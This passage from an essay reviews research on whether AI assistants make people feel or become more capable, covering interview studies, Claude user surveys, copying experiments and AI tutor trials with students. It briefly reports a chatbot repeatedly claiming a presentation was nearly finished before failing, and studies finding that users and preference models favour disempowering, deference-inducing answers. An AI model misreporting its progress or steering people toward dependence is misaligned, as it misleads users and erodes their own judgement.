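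Rhonda had also asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It kept replying that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she made the presentation herself. This is one of the few moments in the study when someone had to show what she could do alone. She kept using the chatbot because one failure mattered less to her than what she felt she had gained.

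### Why the largest gains are hard to interpret

People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. Angela was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist, adviser and big sister, and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with plenty of friends, used AI for paperwork and lesson planning and noticed only modest benefits. Isaac had felt in control of his life since childhood and noticed no change in that feeling.

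The hopeful view predicts this pattern, since people with the least help have the most to gain. But people tend to look for help when things are at their worst, and many of them would feel more capable a year later with or without AI. Angela's manager might have lost his job anyway. Beacock and colleagues had no comparison group of people with similar troubles who didn't use a chatbot, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

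Confidence mattered as well as circumstances. Lila, who had doubted herself long before she used AI, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT, assuming that anything it wrote would be better than her own version, and then berated herself for wasting time. Bandura expected people who doubt themselves to hand over control most readily, and Lila's emails look like an example. Teddy, by contrast, switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck on one of his tasks.

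Many of the people who felt more capable also feared that they were declining. Travis valued AI's help with data analysis, but he had recently caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, describes the same mix of hope and alarm within individuals. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts wondered whether he was losing the ability to read by himself. Both men could be right to feel more capable and to fear decline if they can do more with AI and less without it.

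The Google team deliberately recruited committed users, most of whom used a chatbot every day. People who had tried AI, felt worse and given up were probably not included. The study therefore explains well why people keep using chatbots, but it can't show how often using one makes people feel more capable.

### The conversations people approve of

Interviews also depend on what people notice about themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of situational disempowerment, their term for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions.

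Suppose Hanna, at 40, asks an assistant whether to open her studio. It could convince her that nobody buys small games any more when plenty of people do. It could lead her to put a steady income first, although she has always cared more about making things. Or it could write a resignation letter that she sends in a hurry, damaging relationships she wanted to keep.

Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, Hanna could be highly effective and still disempowered if she were working hard towards a goal that someone or something else had talked her into. Neither a skills test nor a survey question about how capable she felt would detect this.

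The researchers rated each conversation for its *potential* to disempower, because a single transcript seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (roughly 1,150 in the sample) and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000 (roughly 250). RTTNews reports these rates but wrongly describes the distortion as having happened. Some people did come to harm, including a few who sent messages Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These cases don't show how often potential turns into harm.

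Someone who has five conversations a day has 1,300 in less than nine months, but the risky ones were concentrated in subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health. A programmer might therefore never have one, while someone in Angela's position has several. The potential for disempowerment also tended to be greater when users showed signs of vulnerability, and about 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. The people who feel they gain most from AI may therefore include many of those most at risk from it. Angela could belong to both groups, or she could simply have had good advice.

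Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies commonly use people's preferences to train assistants. They first train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then reward the assistant for answers that score well. If people like a ready-made script for a difficult message more than a question about what they want to say, this training will produce more scripts. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It still sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

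People may have good reasons to approve of an assistant's response. Someone who asks for a script for a message and gets a good one has been well served by her own standards, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people may really want to defer. But she clicks the thumbs-up before she has sent the message. A company could learn more by asking her again a week later. Developers also train models on written principles as well as ratings, so users' approval need not determine how an assistant behaves.

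The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because the assistant changed, because different kinds of people left ratings, or because their trust in AI changed.

### Six months with Claude

If AI gives people a false sense of ability, the feeling might fade as they run into its limits, or it might keep growing. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) offers some evidence on how it changes over time. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about their satisfaction with life, their capability, their relationships and how well they knew their own minds.

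Capability was the only one of the four measures to change significantly. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an account from a Chinese business news site, reports a fall from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to about one person in eleven dropping by a full point and nobody else changing. Among people aged 18 to 24, the fall was 0.27, equivalent to about one in four dropping by a point.

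The capability questions covered whether people could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier, were building new knowledge and skills, felt confident in the quality of their work and worked well with others. The first two are about progress, so someone who learned a great deal in her first months with Claude and then levelled off would give lower answers to them without having lost any ability. Zhang (2026) reports in *用了 AI 之后，我变得不幸福了* that agreement fell most on the question about new knowledge and skills, by 0.12 points. Anthropic also thinks people may have felt they were improving more slowly.

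A second Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), reports the young people's fall of 0.27 as a fall on that question alone. But it also describes 0.27 as three times the overall fall, which matches the full capability score, where the overall fall was 0.09, and not the single question. It also reports that people aged 25 to 34 felt less capable in September too, those between 35 and 54 hardly changed, and those over 55 felt slightly more capable.

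The youngest lost the most confidence, perhaps because many young people start a course or a job around September, and it is normal to feel less capable when everyone nearby has more experience. Some may also have spent the summer applying for junior jobs that employers had stopped offering. Increased use of Claude did not explain the fall. 凤凰网 reports that people who used it more over the six months tended to feel slightly more capable. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so it can't tell whether other 20-year-olds lost just as much confidence that autumn.

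Anthropic also didn't test anyone's skills, so the survey answers don't show whether the young users became less able and noticed, or became more able and started comparing themselves with more skilled people.

The public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem criticized the survey's questions, saying it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures" instead of writing new ones (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). People's answers to questions on the same subject agreed only moderately, with a reliability between 0.60 and 0.69, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Unreliable questions make a real change harder to detect, so they don't explain the fall. A bigger problem is that only 28 percent of the original group answered the second survey, and those who had lost interest in Claude may have been less likely to reply.

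On Anthropic's ordinary chat service, neither the time people spent nor the number of conversations they had was related to any of the four scores. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in heavy use appearing harmless. Faisal notes that the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pointed out this conflict of interest but said the result matched his own observations. Anthropic also published the fall among its youngest customers, a result unfavorable to the company.

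### Counting the assistant's skills as one's own

Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask 535 of the users how their skills had changed. Zhang reports that 61 percent said they had improved at something they could already do, 44 percent said they had gained a new skill and 15 percent said a skill had decayed. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 mentioned a decayed skill, compared with 7 percent of those aged 45 and over. The decayed skills included coding, writing, thinking independently, reading closely and remembering things.

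The researchers then judged from people's descriptions that 69 percent of the new skills depended on AI, compared with 39 percent of the improvements to existing skills. A common new skill was building a complete app. Someone who can do this only with Claude is more capable in the sense that she now has an app, but the app is little evidence of her own programming ability. The researchers did not test their judgements by having people work without Claude.

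People who said a skill had decayed did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they count what AI can do as part of what they can do. That might be justified on Clark and Chalmers' view that the tools a person relies on can be part of their mind. A simpler explanation is that gains in other skills make up for the loss. A programmer may write worse code by hand than she used to but plan larger systems than she ever could before, so she could fairly rate herself about as capable as ever.

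AI can affect beginner and expert coders in opposite ways. Of 125 comments about writing code line by line, 31 percent described it as a new skill, 32 percent said the person had handed it to AI, and 17 percent said the skill was decaying. Anthropic suspects that the first group were mostly beginners and that many of the others already knew how to program. A beginner's confidence may therefore rise while an expert worries, even though the expert could still write far better code alone.

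How people felt was more closely related to how deliberately they used AI than to how much they used it. To measure deliberate use, Anthropic asked people whether they chose to use AI each time, sometimes opened it out of habit, could control how much they used it and could easily go a day without it. People who used AI more deliberately tended to feel more capable, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in how capable people felt. Deliberate use had a stronger correlation with knowing one's own mind, at 0.36, which accounts for about 13 percent of the differences on that measure.

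These are correlations between one feeling and another. A person who feels in control of her life will probably also say that she controls her use of AI. The link with capability weakened when the researchers adjusted for some people's habit of rating everything highly, according to 虎嗅网. Age may also contribute, since older people scored higher on both. The average for deliberate use rose from 3.54 at ages 18 to 24 to 4.50 at 65 and over, perhaps because older people had settled ways of working before they started using chatbots.

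Anthropic found that people who felt more capable were more likely to hand whole tasks to Claude instead of working through them with it. This seems to conflict with the idea that delegation destroys confidence. These people may have started out more confident and taken on bigger projects, or their success with those projects may have made them confident. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign some people to delegate and others to work through tasks with Claude.

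### What copying does to confidence

*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment that Yidan Yin and three colleagues ran with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. The researchers assigned each person to do a writing task without AI, by developing their own ideas with AI, or by copying and pasting its answer. Everyone then wrote a second piece alone.

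After the first task, the people who copied felt nearly 20 percent less ownership of the text than those who wrote alone. Their self-efficacy, which Yin's team defined as confidence in doing the task without AI, was nearly 10 percent lower. Those who worked with AI on their own ideas felt much the same as those who wrote alone. The copiers were still less confident after writing the second piece themselves.

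This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's users rated their capability in general, and many probably had Claude in mind. Yin's participants rated what they could do without AI. They had also copied AI's text because the researchers told them to. A manager who gives AI a dull report so that she can work on something harder has a better reason for not writing it herself.

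The copiers probably lost more confidence than skill. A communications professional doesn't forget how to write an email because she pasted one written by AI. She may have thought less of her own writing after comparing it with the AI's, as Lila did. If so, people can also feel less capable than they are, and according to Bandura's theory, that could stop them from trying things they would have managed. Tkacik's article doesn't report how well anyone wrote, so we can't tell from the experiment whether their doubts were justified.

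While copying, people reported up to 29 percent more enjoyment and satisfaction than those who wrote by hand. When they went back to writing alone, their satisfaction with the result dropped to 21 percent below that of people who had written alone both times. A company that asked for a rating after the first task would have concluded that copying was best. Yin thinks the loss of confidence is hard to undo, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, and a few days of ordinary work might have restored people's confidence.

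### Who is dependent?

Longer studies have mostly measured how attached people feel to a chatbot. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT and answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers varied the chatbot's personality, how people communicated with it and what they used it for. According to the summary in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use.

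Anthropic found no such link between time and wellbeing, but it measured different outcomes. Someone can be satisfied with life and still rely on a chatbot for comfort. The trial's link with time is also weaker evidence than the trial's design suggests, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person used the chatbot. Some people may have used it longer because they were already lonely.

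Emotional dependence is also only part of what matters for agency. Hanna might feel no affection for her assistant and still be unable to write an invoice without it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, researchers from Microsoft and two American universities questioned 290 people aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four called themselves dependent, but they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, many of which build on research into addiction.

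The young people described dependence differently, as a combination of constant use, wanting to save effort and handing over tasks. Those who called themselves dependent also agreed more strongly that they used AI to improve their abilities. The typical dependent user gave the highest answer on a five-point scale, and the typical other user gave the second highest. Wanting to improve evidently doesn't stop people from feeling dependent. Some may feel inadequate, which would lead them both to seek improvement and to judge themselves harshly.

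Neither the questionnaires nor the label people chose for themselves shows how they would cope without AI. Some of the 74 might manage perfectly well, and some of the other 216 might be unable to finish an essay but not know it because they have never had to try. The researchers recruited people through a paid survey website and a newsletter for interns, so the numbers also don't show how common dependence is among young adults.

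One way to find out is to have people stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most had used AI mainly to get things done, not for company. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time with people in person and asked them for help with tasks they would have given to AI. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after they started using AI again.

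This complicates the social gains people described to the Google team. Angela felt better able to deal with others, but AI had also replaced her best friend, who "used to be my ChatGPT". A person could handle each conversation more skilfully and have fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues studied people's social lives, but their design would also work for studying competence. Researchers could test what people can do before and after two weeks off AI, and ask them each time what they think they can do.

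### Comparing the feeling with the ability

People's sense of their own capability is most reliable when something other than the assistant quickly shows whether they are right. Liam could see whether his door worked, while Rhonda had only the chatbot's assessment that her presentation was nearly finished. Recent practice without AI also makes that sense more reliable. Someone who last wrote a report without AI two years ago is guessing when she says she still could, and she may overestimate or underestimate her ability.

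Researchers could compare how capable people feel with how capable they are. They could ask people to predict how many of ten tasks they would finish with AI and how many without it, then have them attempt one set with AI and a different, equally hard set without it. The number predicted minus the number finished shows how far people overestimate themselves. Suppose Hanna, at 18, could finish four such tasks before she ever used an AI assistant, and correctly predicted four. A year later, several things might have happened.

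| What has happened (invented figures) | Predicts with AI | Finishes with AI | Predicts alone | Finishes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has learned from the assistant | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| She counts its skill as her own | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Copying has shaken her confidence | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

In all three cases, Hanna could truthfully say in a survey that she takes on bigger challenges than a year ago, because with AI she finishes nine tasks instead of four. A separate question about working alone would identify the third case, but someone would have to test her to tell the first two apart. In the second case she needs practice, while in the third she needs to see that she can still do what she always could.

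The test would need to include people who had given up on chatbots, as well as a comparison group without AI, since people's skills and confidence also change for other reasons, especially at 18. It would work better for programming or writing than for the gains Angela described, which can't be tested as a set of ten tasks. For those gains, researchers could compare people's accounts with their pay, their health records or the opinions of people who know them. Beacock and colleagues did some of this when they interviewed a friend or relative of each of 12 participants.

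Overestimating one's abilities isn't always bad. Sheilagh, an early-career musician in the Google study, said that her chatbot's reassurance reminded her that her dreams were worth pursuing. Bandura would expect that confidence to be fragile until she had some success, but it might keep her writing songs long enough to succeed. If she overrates herself, she loses an evening on the next song, whereas Hanna at 40 could lose her savings by making the same mistake about running a studio.

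## What AI help does to children and students

Children may have both more to lose and more to gain from AI help than adults do. A child who has always had an assistant can't remember working without one, as an adult who learned to write or program before AI can, and she is still forming the habits that adults bring to AI. She may gain more because an eight-year-old mostly learns from whoever her family and school provide, while a 40-year-old can look for a course or a mentor. The evidence on young children comes from experiments in which adults, not AI, helped them.

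### When an adult finishes the puzzle

In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), the psychologist Julia Leonard and her colleagues gave four- and five-year-olds a hard puzzle. An adult finished it for some children and taught others how to carry on. The children whose puzzle the adult had finished gave up sooner on a different hard task afterward. The researchers also watched parents and children do a puzzle together. The more often parents took over, the less persistent they rated their children, though some may have taken over because their children tended to give up.

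An assistant that writes eight-year-old Hanna's whole fox game does what the adult did with the puzzle, except that Hanna asked for it. When an adult takes over a child's puzzle, she may conclude that she was too slow or not good enough, but she has less reason to think so if she asked for help. However, an assistant will finish every puzzle, while adults get tired or busy and leave children to struggle. The experiment is most relevant to software that takes over without being asked, such as a writing program that completes a child's sentence before she has thought of an ending.

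Even infants learn from how hard adults try. For a 2017 paper in *Science*, Leonard, Lee and Schulz had 15-month-olds watch an adult get a toy out of a container and a keychain off a clip. Some infants saw her struggle for 30 seconds before succeeding, while others saw her succeed easily several times. Each infant then got a musical toy with a large button that did nothing. Those who had watched the struggle pressed it nearly twice as often. They also tried harder if the adult had made eye contact and spoken to them.

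*Practice what you preach* (Leonard, Garcia and Schulz, 2019) compared how adults' effort, success and words affected the persistence of 520 children aged four and five. Success mattered most, as children tried harder after seeing an adult succeed than after seeing her fail, and her effort made a difference only if she succeeded. Leonard told the Society for Research in Child Development that it is reasonable for children not to persist for long at something adults can't do. The children persisted most when the adult worked hard, succeeded and told them that trying hard was important.

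An assistant usually succeeds, but a child sees almost none of the work. If she learned from it as the infants learned from the adult, she would be like those who saw the adult succeed easily. She may not treat a chatbot as an example to follow at all, and the adults around her probably influence her more. A girl sees effort followed by success when her father spends an evening with an assistant working out why a program crashes, but not when he gets every answer from his phone in seconds.

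Teaching can also make children less curious about what the teacher leaves out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Elizabeth Bonawitz and her colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could do four things, including squeak and play music. An adult told some children that she would show them how it worked, then made it squeak. Others saw her make it squeak by accident, had their lesson cut short when she left, or were not shown the squeak. Those who had the full lesson played with the toy for less time and found fewer of its other functions. They seem to have assumed that a teacher who knew the toy would have shown them anything else worth finding.

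If Hanna asks how to make the fox move and gets one complete answer, she may also assume there is nothing more to discover. Many assistants end by suggesting what to try next, which could make her more curious or give her less reason to wonder for herself. Less exploration isn't always a loss, because a child who wants the fox to move may be glad to find out quickly.

All these effects appeared within a single session with toys or puzzles. They show that young children quickly adjust how hard they try based on what they see others do, but they don't show how ten years of help would affect a child.

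### Four trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors with older students have lasted weeks or years and had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or over at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose maths classes to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, in a mode designed to guide students instead of answering for them. Students in those classes scored 0.26 SD higher than the others on a maths test, enough to move a student at the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. An outside company wrote and marked the tests, which is a useful safeguard because Google was testing its own product.

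Stronger students gained more. The researchers estimate that students who began 1 SD above average in maths gained about 0.45 SD, while those who began 1 SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The gains came entirely from grade 8. Grade 7 students with Gemini scored 0.08 SD lower than those without it, though only 16 classes in that grade took part.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed low-scoring pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils spent their remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. In a Turkish high-school experiment, this precaution avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot. In Tennessee, maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor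 found similar gains for each hour of practice.

The pupils made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Message records from the second year show that 96 percent tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk". One pupil asked for the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils did not use it noticeably more.

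Students also made little use of an AI tutoring programme other than Khanmigo. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

The third trial found harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university in autumn 2025. (This is not the Liu team that studied fraction problems.) They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would have an AI tutor on their course websites. Within the same course, students in sections with the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students in sections without it. In a group of 100, that would move an average student from the middle to about 36th from the bottom. Across all courses the loss was 0.29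 SD, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Students with access to the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, a drop of 0.90 standard deviations. Nearly three-quarters of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and less than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

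Grades are an imperfect measure of learning, though. If a course awards marks for joining discussions, a student who skips them gets a lower grade even if she understands the material. Instructors also mark differently, and with only 30 of them, a few strict ones could affect the result.

An earlier World Bank trial in Nigeria, described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. First-year senior secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot to learn English in a six-week after-school programme, with teachers guiding them. Students randomly offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher than the others on a test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 SD higher in English alone. The other students had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may have come from extra teaching time.

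### Why the tutors had such different effects

Teachers, actual use and the activities that AI replaced all differed between the trials.

| Trial | What teachers did | How much students used AI | What it replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Planned and led each lesson | About 15 hours over the trial | Half of ordinary maths lessons | 0.26 SD higher |
| Tennessee | Supervised practice; pupils decided whether to ask the tutor | About 1.7 short chats a week | Other remedial practice, often with software | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
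| US university | Chose the tutor's materials and settings | Left to students | Some course activities and, by users' accounts, questions to instructors | Grades 0.37 SD lower |
| Nigeria | Guided after-school sessions | Six weeks of sessions | Nothing at school | 0.31 SD higher |

Teachers in Sierra Leone did much of the work that American pupils had to do for themselves. They set a goal for each lesson and wrote the first messages for students to type. Students worked in pairs, one typing while the other took notes, and afterwards the class discussed what it had learned. Students couldn't switch to an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers had locked the students' accounts in the guided mode. The share of messages from conversations aimed at getting solutions fell from 25 percent in the first week to 6 percent in the last.

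In Tennessee, pupils who were stuck had to notice that they needed help, decide to ask for it and explain what confused them. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for keen students, but that most did not use it well. A tutor that only responds to questions requires some initiative from pupils, so it may be least useful to those with the greatest need for help.

Close supervision has worked elsewhere too. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, run by Google and the maths platform Eedi. Expert tutors checked each message the AI drafted before pupils saw it. These pupils solved 66.2 percent of new problems afterwards, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils taught by human tutors without AI. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all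 had access to Khan Academy. They attribute the learning gains to support and supervision in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*.

However, the Sierra Leone trial can't show how much of the gain came from AI. Students with Gemini also worked in pairs, followed a carefully planned lesson and discussed it as a class. Teachers in both groups received the same training, but those without Gemini were told to teach as usual. It would be useful to compare the Gemini classes with classes that used a textbook but had the same pair work, planned lessons and discussion.

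What AI replaced probably matters as much. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier teaching software helped most where it replaced especially weak instruction. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so half an ordinary lesson may be fairly easy to improve on. An American undergraduate who asks a chatbot instead of joining a discussion may be giving up something better.

AI help doesn't always hurt university students' learning, either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students prepared for an exam with prizes for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students did not read less. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD when instructors designed their own uses of AI. Most of its tests were supervised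 pen-and-paper exams, which are better evidence of learning than course grades because AI could not have written the answers.

The 0.08 SD gain in Tennessee falls within the plausible range for the effect in Sierra Leone, so those two trials do not necessarily disagree. The university result is harder to reconcile with the others.

Students who started at a disadvantage often gained least. In Nigeria, as in Sierra Leone, the benefits were larger for those who started with better results. At the American university, the estimated loss was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences, but their pupils all started with low scores. AI tutors could therefore help schools in poor countries catch up with those in rich ones while widening the gaps between students in each classroom.

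### Curiosity, careers and projects of their own

The main result in all four trials was a test score or a grade. A higher score can increase agency if the student can do more as a result, but these results don't show whether students chose harder problems, kept trying after losing access to the AI, or started anything that wasn't assigned.

Teachers in Sierra Leone described students rushing to class and asking for more time with Gemini. Students in the other classes pressed to join. They may have been curious about maths, or just excited about tablets and computers. At the American university, the fall in participation suggests less interest. But a student who gets a deadline from the tutor has less need to open the course page, and may be just as interested in the subject.

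One randomized trial did measure motivation, but it gave the AI to teachers. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that these teachers' students felt less motivated to learn. The harm was greater for students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial, and their scores on standardized final exams also fell. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, adds that students found the classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. AI can therefore reduce a child's motivation even if she never uses it, perhaps because less of an AI-written lesson comes from the teacher.

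The evidence on career aims is thin. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a semester-long experiment in one university economics course. Students allowed to use AI reported more confidence and a better understanding of the subject. They also became more likely than the other students to say they would choose a career that involved a lot of AI. This suggests a change in the kind of career they wanted, but doesn't show that they became more ambitious.

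Many children already use chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025, 64 percent of American teenagers said they used them, and about three in ten said they did so every day. More than half had used one for help with schoolwork, and about one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. In a separate Pew survey that year, about one in ten parents of children aged 5 to 12 said their child used a chatbot. These figures are at least a year old, and use has probably grown since.

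*AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,200 students aged 18 to 24 whose most common use of AI, at 49 percent, was starting papers and projects. This could be good or bad for agency. AI may help a student who is stuck to start writing, but she may also let it choose her subject, which is one of the few parts of an assignment that is her own. The survey doesn't distinguish students who ask for background reading from those who ask what their essays should be about.

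Favero and colleagues think that low confidence and reliance on AI reinforce each other, much as Bandura expected of people who let others act for them. They suggest that teaching students about AI's limits may help, since students who understand those limits report higher self-efficacy. But this may be because confident students notice an assistant's mistakes sooner.

The most prominent warning about children is the Brookings Institution's *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (January 2026). Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop and their colleagues consulted more than 500 students, parents, teachers and others in 50 countries and reviewed over 400 studies. They concluded that the risks of AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits, partly because children who let AI think for them may not develop the abilities they need to benefit from it. They thought the harms were fixable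 and did not recommend keeping AI out of schools.

The researchers called their method a "premortem", which means imagining how something could fail before it does. This is a sensible way to find dangers early, but it can't show how common they are. A teacher who says her pupils have stopped thinking for themselves may be right about AI, or may be describing a change that began with phones or the pandemic. Many of the studies then available also involved university students or adults, so the conclusion about young children depends heavily on judgement.

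The biggest gap in this research is on projects children choose for themselves. Surveys can count how many children have made a game or a story with AI, but not how many would otherwise have made one by hand or spent the afternoon on something else they cared about. A school could learn more by giving every pupil a free afternoon each week and an equal budget, offering AI to randomly chosen classes, and recording what pupils start, whose idea each project was, and which projects they return to a month later.

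### Does initiative have to form early?

Children matter most in this debate if people can learn to direct their own lives only while they are young. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for something close to this. Its author thinks free time alone won't lead people to art, reading, care for others or politics, because these all need a capacity for self-directed activity that grows through practice among people who take them seriously. The author warns that people can form this capacity only early in life, and that adults who lose their jobs to AI will already have formed most of their habits.

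The essay's strongest evidence is about reading. It cites long-term research in which attitudes formed by late adolescence explained a third of the differences in how much adults read forty years later. It reports that 14 percent of American 13-year-olds read for fun almost every day in 2023, down from 27 percent in 2012. Most of that decline happened before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be its main cause. But children who already read little may find it easier to let an assistant read for them.

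A third is a lot for something measured forty years earlier, but it leaves two-thirds unexplained. It also doesn't show that the attitudes caused the later reading. Some people may like books at both 17 and 57 because of their temperament, or because they grew up and stayed among readers. Even if early attitudes do matter, people may keep them because nothing in their lives prompts a change, rather than because change has become impossible. The author also runs an organisation that teaches through Socratic dialogue, and discloses this interest.

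Business owners in Togo learned to show more initiative in middle age, which is evidence that people can still learn it after childhood. But they already rated themselves highly on initiative, so the training may have strengthened a capacity they had formed long before. Testing the same course on adults who have never started anything would be more informative.

Relying on AI in childhood would do much more harm if it fixed a child's habits for good than if it only delayed her learning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Hanna's skill at making games grows by 10 percent a year if she does much of the work herself and by 7 percent if she leaves it to an assistant. If she leaves it to the assistant from age 8 to 18, she ends up with about three-quarters of the skill she could have had. If she then switches to the faster rate, she needs about three more years to reach the level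 she could have had at 18. But if her habits are fixed and she continues at the slower rate, by 40 she has about two-fifths of the skill she could have had.

The developmental experiments don't settle which of these is more realistic. They show how readily young children respond to the people around them, which could mean that early experiences have lasting effects or that children will respond just as readily to better ones later. Rats that had control in adolescence were still protected as adults, which supports the first possibility, but their experience was very different from a childhood with a chatbot.

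A sensible parent might still worry more about an eight-year-old than about herself. Skills build on one another, and a child who never learns to read closely will find many later subjects harder. She could still learn at 30, but a job and children may leave her less time for it. But a child has parents and teachers who can notice that she has stopped trying and change how she uses AI, while many adults have nobody who would notice.

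None of the four tutoring trials included children as young as eight, and nobody has yet grown up with these assistants. A child who was eight when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is now about 12 and will turn 18 around 2032. For much of the time since ChatGPT appeared, assistants were far weaker than today's. To learn how a childhood with AI affected her, researchers will need to start measuring well before 2032 what she can do and what she wants to do.

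## Whether design and manner of use decide the outcome

Two children who start using AI at eight could reach 18 with very different abilities if one had an assistant that gave answers and the other had one that gave hints, or if they used the same assistant in different ways. On the conditional view, these details matter more than whether a child uses AI at all. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, suggests that the educational value of AI may depend less on the model than on the teaching methods and rules around it.

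Liu and colleagues compared people who asked AI for hints with people who asked for answers. This comparison does not easily test this view, because people chose which to ask for. Two other experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same tool.

### Answers or hints

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand students in about 50 maths classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. A third group had a tutor built on the same model. The researchers gave this tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and instructed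 it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

These figures combine the average score of the classes without AI with the estimated effect of each tool, both reported in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

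The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about 0.2 SD. The tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and barely changed exam scores.

Students most often asked the plain chatbot, "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it this ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Bastani and colleagues think students lost ground on the exam mostly because they copied answers. The chatbot's mistakes could also have taught them wrong methods, but their losses were not clearly larger on problems where it made more reasoning errors. A current assistant would get nearly all of these problems right, which would make copying even more tempting.

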